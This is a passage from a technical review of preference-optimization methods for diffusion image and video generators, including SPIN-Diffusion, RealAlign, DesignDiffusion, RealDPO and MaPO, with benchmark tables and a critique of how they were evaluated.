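At $\beta = 1$, one round goes all the way to the training distribution. At $\beta = 2$, it closes half of the gap in log-odds, so the share of watercolours would go from 40% to 62%, then 72%, then 76%. Training longer within the first round can't take the model past 62%. At $\beta = 0.5$, the first round would overshoot to 96%, and the next would return to 40%. (The $\beta$ in the experiments multiplies squared denoising errors, so its values aren't comparable with these.)

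Starting from the same checkpoint, Yuan and colleagues trained one copy of the model for more epochs against the original opponent and another in the second round, against an updated opponent. PickScore and HPS fell in the prolonged first round, while the second round did much better. Updating the opponent therefore seems to help in a way that extra training doesn't.

### The training images set the ceiling

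In the NeurIPS version of the paper, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a method for matching a distribution cannot, in principle, do better than that distribution. More rounds of training don't raise this limit because the preferred images are the same in every round.

When a model is already better than its training set, SPIN-Diffusion's labels are mostly wrong, because the model's own image is usually the better one and training pushes the model away from it. Pick-a-Pic's images could improve Stable Diffusion 1.5, but they would probably make a current generator worse. Diffusion-DPO is somewhat less exposed because it compares two old images with each other, and the difference between them may still be useful even if both are worse than the model's own output.

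The ceiling applies to the whole distribution, but a model can still score above the average of its training images. It can do this by overshooting or through guidance, which changes the images without changing the weights. Yuan and colleagues generated images with a guidance scale of 7.5, so those images don't come from exactly the distribution that the theorems describe.

### The experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5

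Yuan and colleagues used the winning images from Pick-a-Pic as the training set and ignored the losers. They also ran SFT on the same winners and trained their own Diffusion-DPO model on the full pairs. These are average scores on Pick-a-Pic's 500 test prompts:

| | PickScore | Aesthetic predictor | HPS | ImageReward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untuned | 21.20 | 5.77 | 0.270 | 0.82 |
| SFT on the winners | 21.45 | 5.95 | 0.275 | 1.11 |
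| Diffusion-DPO, their own run | 21.89 | 5.89 | 0.275 | 1.05 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 1 | 21.67 | 6.12 | 0.273 | 1.01 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 2 | 21.96 | 6.24 | 0.275 | 1.11 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 3 | 22.00 | 6.25 | 0.276 | 1.12 |

Their Diffusion-DPO run is a fairly demanding baseline, since the model that Wallace and colleagues released reached a PickScore of only 21.59. The win rates against it show where SPIN-Diffusion's lead lies:

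| Share of prompts won against their Diffusion-DPO | PickScore | HPS | ImageReward | Aesthetic predictor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on the winners | 26.8% | 48.2% | 51.4% | 52.8% |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 1 | 37.2% | 35.6% | 40.6% | 74.8% |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 2 | 56.8% | 49.0% | 52.6% | 86.6% |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 3 | 62.4% | 56.2% | 55.8% | 86.8% |

With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points. The final model's lead on HPS and ImageReward is therefore small but probably real for these prompts, and its lead on the aesthetic predictor is huge. The abstract overstates the second round's results by claiming that it beats the earlier preference methods on every metric. This is true of the model that Wallace and colleagues released, but on HPS the second round was level with the paper's own Diffusion-DPO run. (The paper is also inconsistent about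 the final model's win rates over untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5. The introduction gives 79.8% by PickScore and 88.4% by the aesthetic predictor, while the detailed results give 87.0% and 93.8%.)

The three rounds lasted 50, 500 and 200 steps. Yuan and colleagues chose these numbers, along with $\beta$ and the learning rate, by searching for the best results on validation prompts. The third round had fewer steps than the second and a learning rate 400 times smaller, so the weights could move only about a thousandth as far as in the second. This makes the levelling off of scores in the third round poor evidence that the model had reached the training distribution.

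SPIN-Diffusion also took more compute to train than Diffusion-DPO. It trained for 750 steps in total, compared with 350 for the Diffusion-DPO run with the same batch settings, and it had to generate new losing images for every round. The "less data" in the abstract refers to the human-rejected images, which SPIN-Diffusion doesn't need.

The advantage is narrower on other prompts. The comparison on PartiPrompts includes only the Diffusion-DPO model that Wallace and colleagues released, not the stronger one that Yuan and colleagues trained.

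| PartiPrompts | PickScore | Aesthetic predictor | HPS | ImageReward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on the winners | 21.97 | 5.86 | 0.281 | 1.16 |
| Diffusion-DPO, released model | 22.27 | 5.78 | 0.282 | 1.15 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 3 | 22.34 | 6.05 | 0.281 | 1.09 |

SPIN-Diffusion leads clearly on the aesthetic predictor and slightly on PickScore, roughly ties on HPS, and scores lowest on ImageReward. On the HPSv2 prompts, it again leads clearly on the aesthetic predictor (6.34, compared with 6.04 for SFT and 6.03 for Diffusion-DPO) and scores lowest on ImageReward, though by a smaller margin.

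### Five images, one kept

All these scores come from a generous test. Each model generated five images per prompt, and the program kept the one with the highest average of PickScore, HPS, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor, then reported those same four scores for it.

Scoring only the best of five images raises every model's scores. Untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 gets 0.82 on ImageReward here, while Li and colleagues reported 0.09 for it on Pick-a-Pic's test prompts. The comparison between models is less distorted, because every model got five attempts, but it still favors models whose scores vary more. If a model's scores follow a bell curve, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. This may not matter to users who generate several images and keep one, but someone who generates a single image would want to know the average score.

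The average used to choose the image is also a poor summary of quality. It is the mean of four raw scores on different scales, with PickScore around 21 and HPS around 0.27. HPS varies by only a few hundredths, so it has almost no influence on which image the program keeps. The paper also reports this average as an overall result, giving 7.41 for the final SPIN-Diffusion model and 7.28 for its Diffusion-DPO run. Nearly two-thirds of the difference comes from the aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt. Converting each score to standard deviations before averaging would have avoided the problem of scales.

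The paper has no error bars and no human comparison. PickScore was also trained on the choices of the same web-app users whose favourite images were used to train SPIN-Diffusion. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether people prefer SPIN-Diffusion's images to those from a well-trained Diffusion-DPO model.

### How much human choice is left in the data

SPIN-Diffusion doesn't need preference pairs. It never uses the rejected images, and it would run on any collection with one image per prompt, including photographs.

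The experiment, however, trained on the winners of preference pairs, each of which people had chosen over another image. Yuan and colleagues mention that developers can also get good training images by choosing those that a reward model scores highly. That would replace human comparisons with reward-model scores, but the method would still need some way to select images good enough to imitate.

Other generators, including Dreamlike and an early version of SDXL, also supplied the winners, so Stable Diffusion 1.5 was learning partly from a stronger model. This experiment therefore can't show that the method improves performance "without the need for supervision from more advanced models", as the NeurIPS version claims, though that may be possible in principle.

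SPIN-Diffusion gained most on the aesthetic score, even though the aesthetic predictor barely beats chance at picking the users' winners. That gain most likely came from the look of the Dreamlike and SDXL images, which the untuned model's own images lacked, rather than from the users' choices.

The Diffusion-DPO run fits this explanation. Its winning and losing images both came from the app's generators, so much of their shared style cancelled in the loss, and the model's score on the aesthetic predictor rose by only 0.12. SPIN-Diffusion compared those generators' images with Stable Diffusion 1.5's own, so the whole difference in style became part of the training signal, and the score rose by 0.48.

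SFT trained on the same winners, so comparing it with SPIN-Diffusion helps separate the effect of the loss from that of the data. SFT raised the aesthetic predictor's score by 0.18 and PickScore by 0.26, while SPIN-Diffusion raised them by 0.48 and 0.80. Training on good images therefore doesn't explain the full gain. Stopping SFT too early doesn't seem to explain the difference either, because its scores on the validation prompts levelled off after about 50,000 images. The contrast with the model's own output, or the more elaborate training schedule that came with it, must have contributed.

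But the SFT baseline can't show that human selection or stronger generators were unnecessary, because SFT used both too. Training SPIN-Diffusion on a randomly chosen image from each Pick-a-Pic pair would show how much the users' choices contribute. If the scores barely changed, most of the benefit would have to come from the generators. Using Stable Diffusion 1.5's own best images as winners would instead remove the stronger generators' images from the training data.

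Zheng and colleagues come close to removing both. They fine-tuned existing image generators on the standard datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using real images from the training set against the model's own samples. No human preferences or stronger generators were involved. FID improved in all three of their main tests of diffusion models, none of which used guidance:

| Dataset | FID before | FID after |
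| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.79 | 1.30 |
| ImageNet, 64 pixels | 1.58 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet, 512 pixels | 1.96 | 1.26 |

Each round took less than 1% of the epochs used in the original training. This result is the best evidence that a model can learn by treating its own samples as losers, even when the winners contain nothing new. It is also closer to what the theory describes, since FID measures how well the model matches its training images. But these models don't take written prompts, and a lower FID doesn't show that people would prefer the images, so the result supports the mechanism but not the claims about preferences.

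### Later criticism and extensions

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026), a paper on language models, argues that SPIN can become unstable because any model can be optimal under its objective. This can happen with the linear loss $\ell(u) = 1 - u$, which Yuan and colleagues' assumptions allow. When winners and losers come from the same distribution, the average margin is zero for every model, so every model has the same loss and the objective doesn't keep the current one from drifting. The logistic loss is safer because it penalizes margins that vary in either direction. The objection is therefore weaker against the SPIN-Diffusion experiments, which used the logistic loss, than against the general method.

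The paper's other criticism is that SPIN's training objective doesn't match how the model generates. SPIN-Diffusion has a version of this problem. Its loss, like Diffusion-DPO's, can fall even if the model gets worse at denoising the winners.

The moving reference model may also cause problems. Diffusion-DPO penalizes drift from one fixed model throughout training, whereas SPIN-Diffusion penalizes only the drift within each round, so small changes can add up. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) uses SPIN as a baseline and notes that, unlike the paper's own method, SPIN doesn't combine a fixed reference model with a penalty for moving away from the previous version. It also compares SPIN with SePPO, a hybrid that builds pairs from samples of both the current model and a second one, such as the reference model or an earlier version.

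*IMG* (2025) keeps the human-style comparison and adds self-play to it. Its training objective includes three images for each prompt: a winner $x^w$, a loser $x^l$ and a sample $x^{\text{ref}}$ from the reference model. With $r$ as the reward, it maximizes the average of

$$\underbrace{r(c, x^w) - r(c, x^l)}_{\text{DPO}} + \mu\,\underbrace{\big(r(c, x^w) - r(c, x^{\text{ref}})\big)}_{\text{SPIN}}$$

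The first difference captures why one image in the dataset beat the other, and the second captures how the winner differs from what the model already makes. Combining them makes sense if the aesthetic scores above can be taken at face value, because each difference supplies information that the other mostly lacks. The researchers set $\mu$ to 1, which weights the two differences equally.

*Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* compared several preference methods, starting from a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model already trained with SFT. The researchers left out SPIN-Diffusion because they found no valid source code for training it from such a model. After SFT, the model's images should already be closer to the winners, so testing SPIN-Diffusion from this starting point would show how much the contrast with the model's own output still adds.

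## Photographs as the preferred images

Other generators made the winning images in SPIN-Diffusion's experiment, so a model that learned to match them could only be as good as those generators. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* starts from this limit. If both images in a pair are generated, even the winner can be poor, and the label doesn't show the model what a good picture looks like, whereas a photograph does.

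Chen and colleagues also examined existing training methods and found that training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on preference pairs often made surfaces in its images smoother without making the images look more realistic overall. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium against a reward model raised its preference scores but made its images more uniform in style. Their own method, RealAlign, uses professional photographs from HPDv3 as the preferred images.

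### The camera-against-generator shortcut

Photographs tend to differ from generated images in many ways that have little to do with quality, such as depth of focus, range of colours and style of framing. If every winner is a photograph and every loser is generated, any of these traits can help predict which image is labelled the winner.

Suppose that most of the photographs have blurred backgrounds and most of the model's own images don't. Learning to favour blur might be enough to raise the margin on a typical pair to 3. The push on that pair would then have fallen from 0.5 to 0.047 before the model had learned much about hands. The trained model would have a very low loss, but it would blur backgrounds even in pictures where nobody wants it.

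The difference between the photographs and the generated images is itself a problem. Diffusion-DPO reweights images that the reference model can already produce, and many professional photographs are probably unlike anything that Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes. Chen and colleagues expect this mismatch to make preference training less stable, so they first move the model toward the photographs and then train it on pairs. They don't test whether the model learns shortcuts.

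### First stage: photographs against the model's samples

The first stage uses Diffusion-DRO, a method from *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*. It is based on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. This normally means alternating between two steps, fitting a reward that ranks the examples above the model's own output and training the model to do well on that reward. Diffusion-DRO uses DPO's implicit reward, so the generator that does best on the reward is the trained model itself. The second step therefore only requires copying the weights, as in SPIN-Diffusion.

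For each photograph $x$ with caption $c$, a copy of the model starts generating an image from the same caption and stops at a noisy intermediate image $x'_t$. The loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\max\big(m,\; s(x, c, t, \theta) - s'\big)$$

$$s' = \|\epsilon_{\text{copy}}(x'_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x'_t, c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon_{\text{copy}}(x'_t, c) - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x'_t, c)\|^2$$

Here $s$ is again the change in denoising error relative to the reference model, measured on the photograph. $s'$ is the same change measured on the model's own image, with the copy's prediction in place of the true noise. Lowering the loss improves denoising on the photograph, as SFT does, and is also supposed to push the model's predictions away from the copy's. Once the difference falls below the threshold $m$, set at −0.001, the loss becomes flat and the example stops contributing.

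The published settings make it doubtful that the model's own samples push the model during training. The program refreshes the copy after every update, so the copy and the trained model are identical whenever it computes the loss. Their squared difference is then zero, and so is its gradient, because a square is flat at its minimum. Taken literally, the algorithm is SFT on the good examples, and the model's own samples only affect when an example stops counting. They could push the model if the copy lagged behind it, for instance if the code drew samples from the running average of the weights that it also keeps.

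In the original experiments, Diffusion-DRO did better than ordinary SFT. Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained with Diffusion-DRO on 500 Pick-a-Pic images with high HPSv2 scores beat an SFT model trained on the same images in 71.2% of comparisons by PickScore and 57.8% by ImageReward. Something in the method evidently helps, but it may not be the contrast with the model's own images. Crowd workers preferred Diffusion-DRO to the untuned model on 75% of 60 prompts, but they preferred it to Diffusion-DPO started from the SFT model on only 57%, too close to half to show which is better.

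All 500 of those examples were generated images. Photographs are further from the model's own output, and Chen and colleagues kept most of the original settings. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 1,600 updates of 256 examples each. If this stage used the same 512 photographs as the second stage, each photograph was used about 800 times.

### Second stage: photographs against repainted copies

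The second stage uses ordinary Diffusion-DPO, with the model from the first stage as both the starting point and the reference model. To make a loser, a program damages the photograph:

1. U²-Net, a network that finds the most noticeable part of a picture, marks the main subject.
2. An inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 repaints the marked region, using the photograph's caption as its prompt.
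3. PickScore compares the two versions, and the program drops the pair unless the photograph scores at least 0.02 higher.

The repainted subject usually has worse details or fits the caption less well. The framing and background stay largely the same, so their contributions to the loss mostly cancel, as those of the matching backgrounds do in Di3PO. If both images have a blurred background, for example, the blur can't help the model learn which one is preferred. The remaining signal comes from the subject, where a viewer would notice a bad hand or face.

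Some of the shortcut remains inside the marked region, where the preferred image has a camera's pixels and the rejected one has a generator's. The model can therefore learn to favor photographic texture even if the repainted subject is well formed. The mistakes also come from an old inpainting model. Stable Diffusion 1.5 probably makes similar ones, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium may rarely do so, in which case some of its pairs train it to avoid images that it wouldn't have made.

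### Results with 512 pairs

For comparison, Chen and colleagues used Diffusion-DPO models trained on Pick-a-Pic's 851,000 pairs. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic's test prompts and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on DrawBench, averaging over five images per prompt. The DeQA model rates technical image quality, and HPSv3 is the successor to HPSv2.

| | SD 1.5, untuned | Diffusion-DPO | RealAlign | SD 3.5 Medium, untuned | Diffusion-DPO | RealAlign |
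| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PickScore | 20.65 | 21.03 | 21.04 | 22.42 | 22.70 | 22.80 |
| ImageReward | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 1.08 |
| HPSv3 | 5.98 | 6.80 | 7.33 | 10.03 | 10.79 | 12.77 |
| DeQA | 3.70 | 3.78 | 3.96 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.26 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 5.48 | 5.59 | 5.64 | 5.44 | 5.44 | 5.55 |

RealAlign matched or slightly beat Diffusion-DPO on most measures with a tiny fraction of the pairs. The DeQA scores for the newer model best support the paper's motive, because training on Pick-a-Pic's old images lowered the technical quality of its output, while training on photographs raised it. The large gains on HPSv3 are less convincing, because HPSv3 comes from the same project as the photographs' source, HPDv3, and may score similar pictures higher.

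RealAlign also slightly improved prompt following. On DPG-Bench, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rose from 83.40 to 85.43, compared with 84.71 for Diffusion-DPO.

Eighteen people then compared images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 60 prompts, 15 each for anime, concept art, paintings and photographs. A model won a prompt if most participants preferred its image. Overall, RealAlign beat both the untuned model and Diffusion-DPO. The anime and concept art prompts are the most interesting because the training photographs contained neither. Of these 30 prompts, RealAlign won 22 against the untuned model and 19 against Diffusion-DPO. The first result is unlikely to be luck, but a result at least as good as the second would occur about one time in ten if the two models were equally good.

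### What each stage adds

The next table shows what happened when Chen and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with only one of the stages.

| | PickScore | HPSv3 | DeQA | Aesthetic predictor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untuned | 20.65 | 5.98 | 3.70 | 5.48 |
| Repainted pairs only | 20.74 | 6.11 | 3.93 | 5.52 |
| First stage only | 20.87 | 6.83 | 3.75 | 5.57 |
| Both | 21.04 | 7.33 | 3.96 | 5.64 |

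Training on the repainted pairs alone provided nearly all of the gain in technical quality but little of the gain in preference scores, while the first stage alone did the reverse. Together, the two stages raised PickScore and HPSv3 by more than the sum of their separate gains. This fits the explanation that the pairs become more useful once the model's images are closer to the photographs.

Another possible reason the pairs did little for preference scores on their own is that the second stage used a learning rate about 40 times lower than the first and fewer updates, so the weights could change much less. Running the second stage alone for longer, or at a higher rate, would show whether the distance from the photographs was the obstacle. Replacing the first stage with ordinary SFT on the same photographs would show whether Diffusion-DRO was needed.

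RealAlign can also follow other preference training. When Chen and colleagues applied it to a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model already trained with Diffusion-DPO, it improved every reported measure and brought the model to about the level of Liang and colleagues' step-by-step method. It also improved every reported measure for a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained with Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and the example images show more natural light and colour. This suggests that photographs supply something the earlier training lacked. A control with the same amount of extra training on other images would strengthen the evidence.

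### PickScore's part in choosing the pairs

The researchers describe the pipeline as needing no human annotation, but it relies on PickScore, which was trained on human choices. The selection starts with 25,096 photographs, and a filter keeps the 10,475 with above-average colourfulness. Requiring a minimum gap in PickScore then reduces the repainted pairs to 4,041. The remaining photographs are ranked by PickScore, and the top 512 become the training set. PickScore is also one of the reported measures, so some of the improvement on it is circular.

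An experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows how much the selection matters:

| Gain over the untuned model | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | DeQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No selection | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| Top 512 by PickScore | 0.40 | 0.16 | 1.27 | 0.26 |
| All three steps | 0.39 | 0.22 | 1.35 | 0.26 |

Over 40% of the gain in PickScore and most of the gain in ImageReward depended on which photographs were used, but the improvement in technical quality hardly did. Photographs therefore seem to improve technical quality almost regardless of the choice, while matching Diffusion-DPO on preference scores requires a model of human preference to choose them.

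The filter removed 61% of the repainted pairs. PickScore values in the results are around 21. If the threshold of 0.02 is on that scale, it is tiny, and in most pairs the repainted version must have scored about as high as the photograph, or higher. In that case, either repainting often did no harm or PickScore failed to detect the damage. Some software reports PickScore on a scale a hundred times smaller, and on that scale the threshold would be strict, leaving only clear cases.

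Training on more than 512 photographs brought diminishing returns. Chen and colleagues conclude that quality matters more than quantity, but each larger set also included photographs that PickScore ranked lower, so quantity and quality changed together.

### Whether the winners have to be photographs

In the same pipeline, generated winners did better. Chen and colleagues replaced the photographs with images from Pick-a-Pic, and then with popular AI-generated images from Civitai, a website where users share models and pictures. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5:

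| Source of the winners | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | DeQA | Aesthetic predictor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs | 21.04 | 0.38 | 7.33 | 3.96 | 5.64 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 21.26 | 0.67 | 7.85 | 3.68 | 5.86 |
| Civitai | 21.57 | 0.74 | 8.67 | 4.01 | 5.96 |

The Pick-a-Pic row partly supports the paper's criticism of generated winners, since training on them left technical quality slightly below the untuned model's 3.70. The Civitai row contradicts it, because training on carefully chosen generated images beat training on photographs on every measure, including technical quality, so good winners don't have to be photographs. However, the comparison favours generated images, because most of the scorers were trained largely on them and many of the test prompts ask for illustrations. A human study of the three models would help to settle how much this matters.

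The choice of loser made little difference. When the losers were entirely new images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from the photographs' captions, scores on PickScore, DeQA and the aesthetic predictor were at least as high as with repainted losers. ImageReward fell slightly, from 0.38 to 0.35, and HPSv3 from 7.33 to 7.09. Stronger inpainting models gave similar results. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust and that most of the improvement comes from the photographs.

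This result also weakens the argument for repainting. When the loser is generated from scratch, its framing, colour and focus can all differ from the photograph's, so a model can use those differences as a shortcut. If the shortcut did serious harm, models trained on such pairs should have scored clearly worse. Perhaps the first stage had already removed much of the difference in look, or perhaps the automatic scorers reward a photographic look and so can't detect the harm. To find out, a researcher could collect pairs in which people preferred a generated image to a photograph of the same subject. If a trained model's implicit reward still favoured the photographs, the model would have learned to recognise photographs rather than what people prefer.

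### DesignDiffusion: keeping the worst of ten samples

A real image should be better than an average sample from the model, but the model sometimes produces good samples, and using those as losers would train it away from images it should keep producing. *DesignDiffusion* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by generating ten candidates for each prompt and using only the worst as the loser.

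They wanted a model that makes posters, logos and other designs containing text. They first fine-tuned SDXL on a million real designs found through Google Image Search, then trained it with Diffusion-DPO on 1,500 pairs. The winner in each pair is a real design. To find the loser, they used a vision-language model to read the text in ten candidates and picked the one with the least accurate text.

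By the end of the first round of training, the model's text accuracy was 61.6%. If that is the chance that an image has all its text right, a randomly chosen loser would usually be spelled correctly, and the model would learn nothing about spelling from the pair. If the ten candidates also succeed or fail independently, all of them would be correct less than 1% of the time. Prompts vary in difficulty, so this must happen more often with short, easy texts, but choosing the worst of ten still makes it much more likely that the loser has the spelling errors that training is meant to correct.

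Preference training raised text accuracy from 61.6% to 63.1%. This gain is smaller than the earlier one from spelling out the requested text for the model letter by letter, which raised accuracy from 38.8% to 57.2%. FID worsened slightly, from 19.29 to 19.87. Wang and colleagues attribute this to choosing losers by text alone, and expect that considering image quality too would help. They didn't try random losers, so the experiment supports the whole procedure but doesn't show how much the worst-of-ten rule contributes.

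The training order resembles RealAlign's. Fine-tuning on real designs more than halved SDXL's FID, from 45.10, before training on pairs began, so by then real and generated designs probably differed less in superficial ways.

### RealDPO: real video of people moving

For some tasks, nearly every sample is bad enough to be the loser in a pair. *RealDPO* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained the video generator CogVideoX-5B to show everyday actions such as eating, walking and shaking hands. It found that the samples for one prompt could all show limbs interacting badly, so annotators could not say which should win. Chen and colleagues described a less extreme form of this problem.

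The winners are real clips from the stock-footage site Pexels. A vision-language model checked the clips first, and then human annotators did. For each clip, the generator makes three unranked losers from the same caption, each from different starting noise. The program stores the losers in compressed form so that training doesn't have to generate them again. The reference model's weights are a slowly changing moving average of the trained model's weights.

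Here CogVideoX-5B starts from a given first frame as well as a caption. The paper doesn't state explicitly whether the losing videos start from the real clip's first frame. If they do, the people, clothes and setting match at the start, and the videos differ mainly in how things move. That would limit the shortcut much as keeping a photograph's background does.

Ten people ranked the results for 18 test cases. These are the scores for three of the five methods in the study:

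| | Overall quality | Motion quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untuned | 65.56 | 65.56 |
| SFT on real clips | 58.22 | 59.11 |
| RealDPO | 73.33 | 71.00 |

The paper calls these figures win rates, but they are better read as ratings, because the overall scores of all five methods average 65 and win rates from a ranking would average 50. SFT on real clips made the videos worse than the untuned model's, so good examples alone weren't enough. The improvement seems to have come from contrasting them with the model's own failures. This is stronger evidence for using losers than RealAlign provides.

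However, automatic measures don't clearly confirm the study's result. Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, rated RealDPO's motion at 91.67% on the same test cases, compared with 90.22% for the untuned model and 92.00% for two methods based on reward models. On a larger public benchmark, it rated RealDPO's motion slightly below the untuned model's. Cheng and colleagues argue that automatic judges are poor at assessing complex movement, so they have reason to trust the human ratings more, but those ratings cover only 18 cases, which is too few to rely on.

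Unfiltered samples work as losers as long as the model fails almost every time. As it improves, more of the losers will be good videos, and training will start to steer the model away from them. A developer would then need something like Wang and colleagues' rule, and a judge that can recognise bad movement as reliably as a program can read misspelled text. Cheng and colleagues' criticism of automatic judges suggests that no such judge existed when they wrote.

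### What photographs can't teach

Photographs can't provide winners for prompts such as "a Pixar lemon wearing sunglasses on a beach" or a dragon on a sofa. A model can learn from photographs how light falls on skin or how fingers hold a cup, and the anime and concept art results suggest that some of this carries over to drawings. But photographs contain no examples of good brushwork or convincing imaginary animals, and their captions don't describe impossible combinations. Scans of paintings and illustrations could fill part of this gap, as real posters do in DesignDiffusion, but a scene that no artist has drawn still needs a generated winner.

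Photographs also reflect particular tastes. Those in RealAlign passed through the photographers' choices, the platforms' standards, a colourfulness filter and PickScore's ranking. These steps removed much of what a user wants when asking for a muted, grainy or deliberately awkward picture.

The more serious risk is that the model drifts toward photographs when the prompt asks for another medium. A preference study could miss this, because some people may prefer a photographic image even when the prompt asks for a painting. Researchers could measure the drift directly by showing people the generated images without the prompts and asking them to name the medium.

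## Pairs made by other models: the problem of distribution shift

Pairs of images from another generator may teach a model little, even if every label is correct, because they compare images that the model hardly ever makes. Photographs are an extreme case of this problem.

### What a pair of rare images leaves open

Suppose that, for the prompt "a lighthouse", a model makes photographic images 70% of the time, oil paintings 29%, pixel art 0.9% and pencil sketches 0.1%. The dataset's images come from other generators, and in its only pair for this prompt, people rightly preferred pixel art to a pencil sketch.

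With exact probabilities, the DPO loss on this pair depends only on the ratio of pixel art to pencil sketches, which starts at 9 to 1. At $\beta = 1$, a margin of 3 requires multiplying that ratio by $e^3$, or about 20, which makes it 181 to 1. All three outcomes in the table reach this ratio, so they have the same loss of about 0.05.

| | Photographic | Oil painting | Pixel art | Pencil sketch |
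| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 70% | 29% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Common kinds unchanged | 70% | 29% | 0.9945% | 0.0055% |
| Common kinds swapped | 29% | 70% | 0.9945% | 0.0055% |
| Pixel art takes over | 6.7% | 2.8% | 90% | 0.5% |

DPO compares the trained model with the reference model only on images in the pairs, so the reference model doesn't rule out any of these outcomes. Reinforcement learning penalizes departures from the reference model on the trained model's own samples. Here those samples are nearly all photographic images and oil paintings, so the penalty would discourage the last two outcomes.

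If training doesn't affect the common kinds of image, users will see almost no difference, because fewer than one image in a thousand changes. A pair in which a photographic image beat an oil painting would have far more effect, because the same margin of 3 would cut oil paintings from 29% of the output to about 2%.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* has a related theorem for text. If a response never appears in the data, a step of DPO training leaves its probability unchanged, so training can't make a good response more likely if the pairs omit it. This holds exactly only if training can adjust each response's probability separately.

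### Side effects in a shared network

A neural network uses the same weights for every image, so training it on images it rarely generates also changes how it draws the ones it commonly generates. This often helps, and it is why off-policy pairs work at all. If the losing sketch shows a lighthouse with two lamps, the model may learn to draw one lamp in its photographic images too.

There can also be unwanted side effects. Pixel art tends to be colourful and pencil sketches grey, so the network can lower its loss by favouring strong colours everywhere. Its photographic lighthouses would then become garish, and the dataset would not correct this because none of its pairs contains a photographic image.

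Diffusion models are especially prone to such effects at high noise, where a noisy sketch and a noisy photographic image look nearly the same. The network has to give similar estimates for both, so training that worsens its estimate for the sketch also disturbs the early steps of generating a photographic image.

### Reference mismatch

*Margin-Aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models Without Reference* (Hong, Paul and colleagues, 2026) calls the gap between the preference data and the reference model "reference mismatch". This is distribution shift measured at the start of training.

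They trace the problem to an assumption in DPO that the pairs come from the ideal generator, $\pi^*$. The derivation doesn't need such a strong assumption. Pairs from any source would lead to the same result if there were unlimited pairs covering every kind of image, the Bradley-Terry labels were correct and the network were flexible enough. The source matters in practice because datasets are limited and may include few images like those the model usually makes.

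To measure the mismatch, the researchers used DINOv2, a network that turns images into vectors, to compare SDXL's images with the training images for the same prompts. Among five tasks, the gap was smallest for general preferences, with Pick-a-Pic as the data. Pick-a-Pic includes images from early SDXL variants, which helps explain the small gap. The gap was larger for depicting a particular culture, avoiding unsafe images and learning a cartoon style, in increasing order. It was largest for personalization, in which the model learns to draw one particular object or animal from a few pictures.

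For the culture, safety and cartoon tasks, Hong and colleagues built new pairs from a pool of 20,000 Pick-a-Pic prompts. They generated the images with FLUX.1-Schnell, a newer generator than SDXL, and filtered them with vision-language models. They then trained SDXL on increasingly large subsets, using SFT, Diffusion-DPO or their own method, MaPO, which has no reference model. MaPO's loss combines SFT on the winner with a term that rewards the model for denoising the winner better than the loser. This term is bounded so that the loser can't dominate training.

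The results follow the size of the gap:

- **Culture.** Diffusion-DPO roughly kept up with MaPO but improved more slowly as the training set grew.
- **Safety.** Diffusion-DPO fell further behind.
- **Cartoon style.** The difference was largest. After training on 5,000 pairs, MaPO drew a landscape as a cartoon, while Diffusion-DPO didn't properly pick up the style.

On Pick-a-Pic, where the mismatch is smallest, Diffusion-DPO and MaPO nearly tied on the preference models. Diffusion-DPO scored 31.1 on HPSv2.1 and MaPO scored 31.2, while both scored 22.9 on PickScore. But MaPO led on the aesthetic predictor, with 6.34 against 6.03.

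Distribution shift would produce this pattern, but the evidence that it did is fairly weak. If the gap had no effect, three tasks would still fall in this order one time in six. The tasks also differ in more than the size of the gap, since learning to draw cartoons is a different problem from learning to avoid nudity. The same vision-language models, with the same scoring instructions, both filtered the training images and graded the results.

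It is also unclear how much the reference model contributes to Diffusion-DPO's problems, because MaPO also has an SFT term that trains directly on the winners, and Diffusion-DPO doesn't. Adding the same term to Diffusion-DPO would show whether the reference model still hurt its results. The personalization results suggest that a reference model needn't be a serious problem. Direct consistency optimization, a specialized method that uses one, scored 89.12 for similarity to the target, close to MaPO's 89.51, even though this task had the largest mismatch. MaPO's lead in matching the prompt was wider, at 73.60 against 70.45.

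### When the model's own images don't match the prompt

An earlier version of the paper shows that the mismatch depends on the prompt as well as the model that made the images. In *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference*, Hong, Paul and colleagues (2024) used SDXL to make both images in each pair. They added "Disney style animated image." or "Pixel art style image." to the start of the prompt for the winner, and "Realistic 8k image." for the loser. They then trained SDXL on 1,000 such pairs for each style, using the original prompts without these prefixes, so that it would learn to produce the style even when the prompt didn't mention it.

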